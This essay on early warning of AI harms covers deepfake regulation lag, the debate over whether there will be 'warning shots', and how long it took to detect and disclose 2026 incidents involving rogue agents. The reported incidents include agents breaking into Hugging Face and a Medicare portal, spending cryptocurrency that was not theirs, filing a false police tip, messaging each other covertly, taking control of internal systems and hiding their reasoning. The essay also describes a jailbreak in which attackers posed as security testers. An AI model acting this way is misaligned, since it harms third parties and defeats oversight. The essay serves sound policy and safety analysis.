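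| May 2025 | The Take It Down Act makes publishing them a federal crime in the United States | 89 |
| September 2026 | New York authorities shut down 12 sites | 105 |
| December 2026 | The EU's ban on AI systems that make them takes effect | 108 |

The San Francisco lawsuit is in AI Incident Database's *Unknown generative AI tools*, and the New York seizures are in the OECD's monitor.

If the closing date for preventing widespread deepfake abuse was March 2022, lawmakers had 51 months from the first reports. An amendment that takes a year would have left a net warning of +39 months, and a new law passed at the speed of the EU's AI Act would have left +6 months. The early reports were clearly a leading signal, but the Take It Down Act came more than three years after the closing date, and the EU's ban almost five years after it.

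Virginia had acted within 19 months, so speed was only part of the problem. One state's law could do little about software that anonymous users had copied thousands of times. Abraham and colleagues contrast this with driverless cars. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in March 2018, Uber suspended testing within nine days, and regulators knew whom to contact. They also find that TikTok's policy reduced the risk significantly, while later international declarations and laws had no effect or seemed to make things worse. TikTok's policy came during the quiet years, when there were few incidents to prevent, so that result is less impressive than it sounds. Still, it makes sense that a company that controls a platform can do more about deepfakes than a declaration can.

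The 2022 date also depends on hindsight. Abraham and colleagues had data up to September 2025, but someone watching in the spring of 2022 could hardly have known that the rise would last. Acting on the first credible cases of a recurring harm is therefore safer than waiting for statistics to confirm a trend.

### What about harms that have never happened?

Incident databases can't warn of the first case of a harm, because they record only past cases. If nobody has ever permanently lost control of an AI system, the databases contain no entries for that harm, and the correct label is "no known cases". Abraham and colleagues stress that this lack of evidence is not evidence of absence.

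The absence of past catastrophes is also weak evidence that the risk is low. If a catastrophe has a constant probability p each year, the chance of seeing none in ten years is (1 − p)^10, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 26 per cent. Ten years without a catastrophe are therefore good grounds for rejecting an annual risk above about a quarter, but they provide little evidence about whether the risk is 1 per cent or 10 per cent. The risk from AI has also clearly not been constant, since the models of 2016 could not have caused most of the disasters that worry people now.

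Smaller incidents can still be informative if they have the same causes as larger ones. Aviation regulators study near misses for this reason, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues hope that agents' minor disobedience can play a similar role. It can do so only if a system capable of a catastrophe would first fail in smaller, visible ways, and counting incidents can't show whether that is true.

### Will there be a warning shot?

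In AI safety, a warning shot is an event that does limited damage and persuades people to prevent something worse. Many people who work on AI policy expect governments to do little until one happens. People disagree about whether one will happen and whether anyone would act on it.

In *Will there be warning shots?*, written in August 2025 for the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence would give no warning. They expect that an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop. They think any AI disaster that people survive would have to come from a much weaker AI, and that people could easily draw the wrong lesson from it. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might say they needed to build better AI quickly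 to defend against the next one.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that dangerous behaviour would ever look alarming enough to serve as a warning while AI systems were still weak. They argue that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not do a tenth of the damage, but might try to escape in a contrived experiment. They predict that people would get used to such attempts, and that "it won't be news" when AI systems try a little harder.

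A forum essay disagrees and gives reasons to expect visible failures first. Developers replace their models every few months, so a model with unwanted goals might expect its successor to have different ones and act before it was likely to succeed. Models' abilities are also uneven. A model might be excellent at hacking but bad at hiding money or predicting what people will do, and its plan would fail halfway. Gradual progress would leave more time for such failures. Another commenter adds that the first system to try something drastic will probably be one that has overestimated its chances, just as the winner of an auction has often overestimated what the prize is worth.

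The evidence so far supports the essay on this point. AI agents have repeatedly broken rules in ways that people noticed, and the Hugging Face intrusion was the first publicly known case of AI agents designing and carrying out such an attack by themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares expected weaker systems to misbehave and gave several examples, so these incidents don't refute them. Their claim about superintelligence is almost true by definition, because a system that could be caught in time would not be the kind they mean. The dispute is about whether AI will pass through a long stage in which it is dangerous but beatable. The incidents of 2026 suggest that such a stage exists, but they can't show how long it will last.

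Whether an event counts as a warning shot depends on how much damage the definition requires. A MIRI staff member, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares, once defined a warning shot as something about as sudden as the attacks of 11 September 2001 and at least a tenth as deadly and shocking, which implies about 300 deaths. The same person guessed a 12 per cent chance that one would ever happen, and called the number very unstable. No AI incident of 2026 comes close to meeting this definition.

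*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* also objects that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition, a warning shot causes nothing terrible, so anyone who wasn't already worried can call it a minor bug that the developer has fixed.

### Would anyone act on it?

A forum analysis from 2026 lists eight conditions for a warning shot to lead to effective limits on AI development. It applies most of them to pandemics, military uses of AI and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A pandemic would be shocking enough, but investigators might never establish that AI had helped cause it, just as they still disagree about the origin of COVID-19. Governments would also want AI's help in developing a vaccine. The analysis concludes that there may well be no warning shot that produces an adequate response.

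The Hugging Face intrusion allows a first test of these conditions, though the judgements in the table are debatable:

| Condition | Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| It happens | Yes |
| There is still time to act | Probably |
| It is shocking | Not to most people, since it injured nobody |
| It is sudden | Yes |
| It is unexpected | Partly: safety researchers had predicted something like it, but many others had dismissed the idea |
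| People attribute it to AI | Yes, without much dispute |
| It turns people against further AI development | Partly |
| Someone has a response ready | Partly: senators had proposals, but no agreement |

The first reactions were mixed. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) asked whether the incident was the alarm bell, a "Three Mile Island for AI", that some security experts had said policymakers would need. Within two weeks, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington to argue for a quick rollout of the model involved, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* found that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the implications. An article in Lawfare pointed out that warnings about AI's dangers can also advertise its power.

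*House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic on their rogue AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 51 members of Congress signed letters in August asking the two companies for explanations and calling for hearings. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September, 76 days after Hugging Face's disclosure. Altman declined to appear, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), and senators disagreed about whether slowing AI down would give China the lead. The subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, wanted developers to pay for damage their systems cause. *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026) notes that this put him at odds with much of the Republican party and the White House, and that the legislation was still to come.

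Yudkowsky and Soares were therefore too pessimistic about attention, because an AI system's escape was big news. They have been more accurate about action. *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems* (Greig and Smalley, 2026) reports that on 17 November two senators from different parties asked the government for a national effort against AI-enabled cyber threats. Better defences are probably worth having, but the forum analysis predicted this response to cyberattacks, with alarm about AI leading to demand for more AI.

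Responses to other shocks have varied. Yudkowsky and Soares note that after COVID-19, which killed millions, governments did not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though many scientists thought a laboratory accident might have started the pandemic. By contrast, testing quickly halted after Uber's test car killed one person. The size of the disaster seems to have mattered less than whether a few identifiable companies could stop what they were doing. Frontier AI developers are also few and identifiable, but users of open-weight models, like people who make deepfakes, are not. If this comparison holds, a warning shot involving a closed model is much more likely to lead to effective action, at least against that model, than one involving an open-weight model.

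*Warning shots*, an essay in the newsletter The Real AI, argues that concern about AI has grown very fast since the start of 2026 and that politicians will act without a disaster, once they realise their own lives are at risk. The essay compares AI to nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before anyone had detonated one. But the comparison also suggests that governments may respond to a warning by speeding up. The first governments to understand the danger of nuclear weapons built them, and the first treaty to cut American and Soviet long-range arsenals took effect almost fifty years later. The United States also took the Soviet satellite Sputnik as a warning in 1957 and sped up its own programmes.

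Preparation can improve the odds of a useful response to an incident. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that after the attacks of September 2001, the American government invaded Iraq, which had little to do with them, because some officials already wanted to and the attacks gave them an excuse. The precedent is grim, but it suggests that people in a crisis use whatever plan is available. A government that had already drafted a law on AI research could pass it in the weeks after an incident, when public attention is highest.

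Without such a draft, debate uses up the warning time. Suppose the last date for restricting automated AI research is the end of 2027, as in Benjamin Todd's faster extrapolation, and an amendment takes a year. The Hugging Face disclosure then gave a net warning of about five and a half months, of which about six weeks remained when the two senators wrote their letter.

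## How quickly are misuse and runaway agents noticed and disclosed?

Lawmakers could not react to the Hugging Face intrusion until the company disclosed it on 16 July 2026. OpenAI's monitoring had raised alerts about its agents' behaviour in late June and early July, but outsiders did not know that. Public reports come late because people first have to notice what happened and then decide to disclose it.

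Delays in noticing and disclosing incidents affect reports of both misuse, in which people use a model to do harm, and runaway agents, which are AI systems that take actions nobody authorised. The developer usually has the best record of either because it can keep transcripts of what its models did.

### How a misuse report comes about

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored campaign that used Claude and followed the usual order of misuse, detection, and then confirmation of the damage. The attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. This worked for a while, until their sustained activity led Anthropic to detect the campaign in mid-September 2025. The company later confirmed that a handful of the intrusions had succeeded.

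Anthropic investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it identified them, notifying affected organisations and working with the authorities. It published its report on 13 November, about 59 days after detection.

The public report did not help the organisations the group had already robbed. The private notices were more useful, because an organisation that knows about an intrusion can change its passwords and look for whatever the intruders left behind. Publication can still help the next targets, and other developers can learn from it what to look for in their own records. Their checks matter because Anthropic sees only what people do with Claude, and a group it bans can move to another company's model or an open-weight one.

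Anthropic had found a less automated case of similar misuse in June 2025, in which a person directed Claude through a series of intrusions. It published that case on 27 August, less than three weeks before it detected the espionage campaign. Publication in June would have given other organisations at least eleven weeks' notice before that detection, though nobody knows how many organisations would have acted on it.

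Some of the delay comes from publishing in batches. Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report covers 37 tracked groups, and a group caught just after one report may go undisclosed until the next. Other delays are better justified, because an early announcement can warn the attackers and investigators may not yet know who the victims are.

Early detection can still prevent most of the harm. In May 2026, Google reported an AI-built attack that defenders had stopped before it was used on a mass scale. The public report came last in this case too, but there was much less damage by then.

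### Six dated cases

The espionage campaign and five incidents with runaway agents have enough dates to measure at least some of these delays.

Hugging Face itself caught and contained the attack on its systems, without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether its own data had been affected. Three days later, OpenAI worked out that its agents were the attackers.

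OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review, begun on 23 July, of 141,006 test runs. By the next day, staff had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The tests were supposed to have no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it on.

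The Medicare case took longer. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages released in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs, and emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, on 10 September.

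Another OpenAI model spent someone else's cryptocurrency during a test on 26 June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the model considered whether it had permission, decided that the funds were "effectively abandoned" and made the payment. OpenAI discovered this in September and disclosed it in mid-October.

In the last case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, relays a report that Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip. The company told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

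| Case | Event | Detection by developer | Notice to those affected | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude | Before mid-September 2025 | Mid-September 2025 | Within about 10 days | 13 November 2025 |
| Claude's break-ins during tests | From April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 27 July | 30 July |
| Hugging Face intrusion | 11–13 July 2026 | 19 July (alert) | 20 July | 21 July by OpenAI; 16 July by Hugging Face |
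| Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, by the Australian government |
| Cryptocurrency payment | 26 June 2026 | September | Unknown | Mid-October |
| False tip to police | 18 July 2026 | After 18 September | 7 October | 9 October |

Hugging Face was unusual in noticing the problem itself. The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had detected nothing. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Philadelphia police were also unaware of Claude's false tip, because their website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. People affected by a runaway agent may therefore get no warning except from the company that ran it.

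### Where the time goes

The calculation below starts from the first known event in each case and treats 12 August as the detection date for Medicare. Some dates are known only to the month, so some medians are ranges.

| Delay | Median | Shortest and longest | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event to detection | 62–81 days | 8 days; 85–114 days | 5 |
| Detection to notice | 10 days or less | About 1 day; 29 days | 5 |
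| Event to notice | 82 days | 9 days; 88–117 days | 4 |
| Detection to publication | 9–32 days | 2 days; about 59 days | 6 |
| Event to publication | 91–97 days | 10 days; up to 120 days | 5 |

Most of the delay comes before developers notice an incident. Once they do, they usually tell the people affected within days.

The main exception is the Medicare breach, which the Australian government announced 97 days after it happened. OpenAI took 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to send an email, and the government took the remaining 14. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, reports that the prime minister was angry at the company, which seems fair at least for the 29 days it took to send the email.

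The government also lost time. OpenAI emailed an inbox for tips from the public at 2.42 am, and nobody at Services Australia saw the message for almost 36 hours. The officials who could coordinate a national response, in the prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator's office, didn't hear of the breach until about 19 September, nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Counting from 10 September therefore overstates the net warning time.

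Notices published quickly can be less complete. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that Hugging Face's first notice described access to limited internal datasets and service credentials. Its fuller account on 27 July added findings about customers' content, and later edits corrected the dates and the explanation of who had run one of the outside systems involved. The first notice was still useful, because without it OpenAI might have taken longer to connect the 19 July alert with an attack on another company.

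### Why the true delays are probably different

These cases are not a random sample. The biggest problem is that the table leaves out incidents nobody has found. If six similar incidents from the same months are still undiscovered, the median incident is one of them, and its detection delay is still growing.

The table also leaves out longer delays that are already known. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that one of the cases OpenAI published in September 2026 involved files its models had uploaded to the public internet about eleven months earlier, in October 2025.

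Some of the delays might have been shorter if developers had been looking. The Claude break-ins went unnoticed from April to July, but staff found them within about a day of starting a search, which the Hugging Face intrusion had prompted. If that intrusion had come in October, Anthropic might have learned of its own incidents three months later, even with the same monitoring. The delays therefore depended more on when companies decided to search than on how long a search takes.

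A quick search can also miss cases. A later scan of 481 million transcripts brought Anthropic's count to four, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

Recent incidents create a bias in the other direction, because a list published in mid-October can include an October incident only if someone found it quickly. On 6 October, an AI model that graded other models tried to upload fraudulent reports, and OpenAI disclosed the incident within ten days. Detection could have improved, but October can't be compared fairly with June until the incidents that took longer to discover are also included.

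All six cases also come from two companies that chose to look for incidents and publish what they found. Meta has said that its models also hacked real systems during tests, but developers that have disclosed nothing could have much longer delays. However, news editors prefer stories about embarrassing delays to stories about prompt notices, which makes slow cases easier to find. The missing incidents probably affect the median more than this preference does, so the true median is more likely above 82 days than below, at least for incidents before July.

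### Alerts that did not stop the intrusion

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the company's own account of them. In late May, an internal team saw an agent leaving messages for other agents on a shared system, and agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity. The staff on call traced it to agents in a hacking test but decided the test could continue.

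On 5 July, a second alert led staff to discover that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. Staff took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and repaired the flaws they knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet early the next day.

After the alert of 19 July, staff began to stop the test within six hours and had fully blocked it by the next day. If the response is to shut down the test, and this takes a day, the net warning for the harm to Hugging Face was:

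| Sign inside OpenAI | Notice date | Closing date | Net warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team sees messages and forbidden internet access | About 26 May | 11 July | About +45 days |
| First security alert | 27 June | 11 July | +13 days |
| Discovery of the internal compromise | 5 July | 11 July | +5 days |
| Alert that led to the shutdown | 19 July | 11 July | −9 days |

The first three were leading signals, and OpenAI concedes that some of them could have triggered an earlier response. It says the leaders responsible for incidents did not recognize the significance of the agents' messages at the time.

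Agents in training often try odd things, and a company that stopped a test after every security alert might finish very few tests. Without knowing how many similar alerts led to nothing, an outsider can't judge whether staff should have stopped the test on 27 June. The company's handling of the 5 July discovery is much harder to excuse, because by then staff had confirmed that agents had taken over part of the company's own infrastructure.

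The same signs might also have helped with other incidents. Most of the 19 cases that OpenAI had published by mid-October happened in May or June. The company has since blocked models from the live internet during training and testing. Doing so in the last days of May would probably have prevented the Medicare breach and perhaps several others.

### PHP and the case for telling people privately

The order of events was better for the October 2026 flaws in PHP. News of the flaws leaked early, and the first attempts to exploit them came before the fix. But because researchers had told PHP's maintainers privately, most sites had a chance to update before the feared mass attacks.

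The researchers had an advantage over the AI companies because they recognized their finding immediately, before anyone had used it to do harm. A developer reading old transcripts learns of a flaw only after its agent has exploited it.

But an agent that breaks into a system has also found a flaw that other people could use. From 19 June until at least mid-September, anyone else who found the same flaw could have used it to get into the Medicare portal. Services Australia had begun repairs by 14 September, four days after OpenAI's email. An email on 12 August could have started that work about four weeks sooner. OpenAI's notice came far too late to warn of the agent's own break-in, but it may have been a leading signal for break-ins by other people.

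An immediate public announcement would have been a mistake because it would have pointed attackers to a flaw that Services Australia had not repaired. The early leak similarly endangered PHP's users. So the affected organisation should be notified as fast as possible, while the public report can reasonably wait for a repair. With *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic took a middle course by notifying the government agencies involved, briefing the White House, and leaving the organisations' names out of the published account.

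### Would legal deadlines have helped?

California, the EU and New York each set time limits for reporting serious AI incidents, but the limits cover different events:

| Rule | Time limit | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers a critical safety incident |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The developer learns that its model was involved |
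| New York's RAISE Act, due to apply from January 2027 | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred |

The EU's limits apply to the first report from developers that have signed the code. OpenAI also has voluntary targets. Fried and Sabin report that it promises to publish clear cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases involving third parties will take longer, and these are often the ones that someone outside the company needs to know about.

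Many of the incidents in the table would probably fall outside these laws. California's definition of a critical incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, though it also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. For example, a spam filter caught a tip about a murder, but this caused no deaths. The AI Act's exclusion for research models could also exempt the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion.

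The next table shows when OpenAI would have had to report two discoveries if the rules had applied. It had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, and its staff found the takeover of its internal service on 5 July. The EU dates use the five-day limit.

| Rule | Medicare report due | Earlier than OpenAI's email by | Report on internal takeover due | Time before the Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
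| California | 27 August | 14 days | 20 July | −9 days |
| EU | 17 August | 24 days | 10 July | +1 day |
| New York | 15 August | 26 days | 8 July | +3 days |

In the Medicare case, even California's relatively long deadline would have brought notice two weeks sooner, but the deadlines would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI documented the breach. Across the four cases with a known event date and notice date, instant notice after detection would have cut the median wait from 82 days to between 58 and 68.

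A short deadline could have made the most difference in the internal takeover, because the larger harm had not happened yet. Three days is still very little time for a regulator to understand a report and order a company to stop a test. It might be enough if officials had agreed beforehand that a confirmed takeover of internal systems would trigger an automatic pause. This would require the law to cover near misses inside a company as well as completed harms.

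A report to a regulator also does not automatically reach the victim. California's reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which would not necessarily have told Services Australia that its portal had a security flaw. A separate duty to notify affected organisations would fix this with little added burden, and developers already notify them in most of the known cases.

If a reporting deadline runs from discovery, it never starts for a developer that never searches its transcripts. Stricter deadlines could discourage companies from searching, especially if they can be fined for reporting late but not for failing to discover an incident. OpenAI and Anthropic found most of these cases by searching for them, and a badly designed law would punish them for it while sparing companies that search less.

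Requiring developers to search for incidents would shorten the longer part of the delay. If a developer checked all its test transcripts every 30 days and notified the people affected within three days of finding an incident, the longest wait would be about 33 days plus the time the search takes, compared with a median wait of 82 days in the known cases. Continuous monitoring could shorten the wait further, and OpenAI says it has extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing.

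Either method works only if the search can detect misconduct. When one OpenAI agent downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data without permission, the AI model grading its work did not consistently flag the behaviour and marked some of the answers correct. The agent had written down its doubts about whether its actions were ethical, which a later search could find. If future models hide their reasoning, as some unreleased ones reportedly do, a monthly search could find nothing while the incidents continue.
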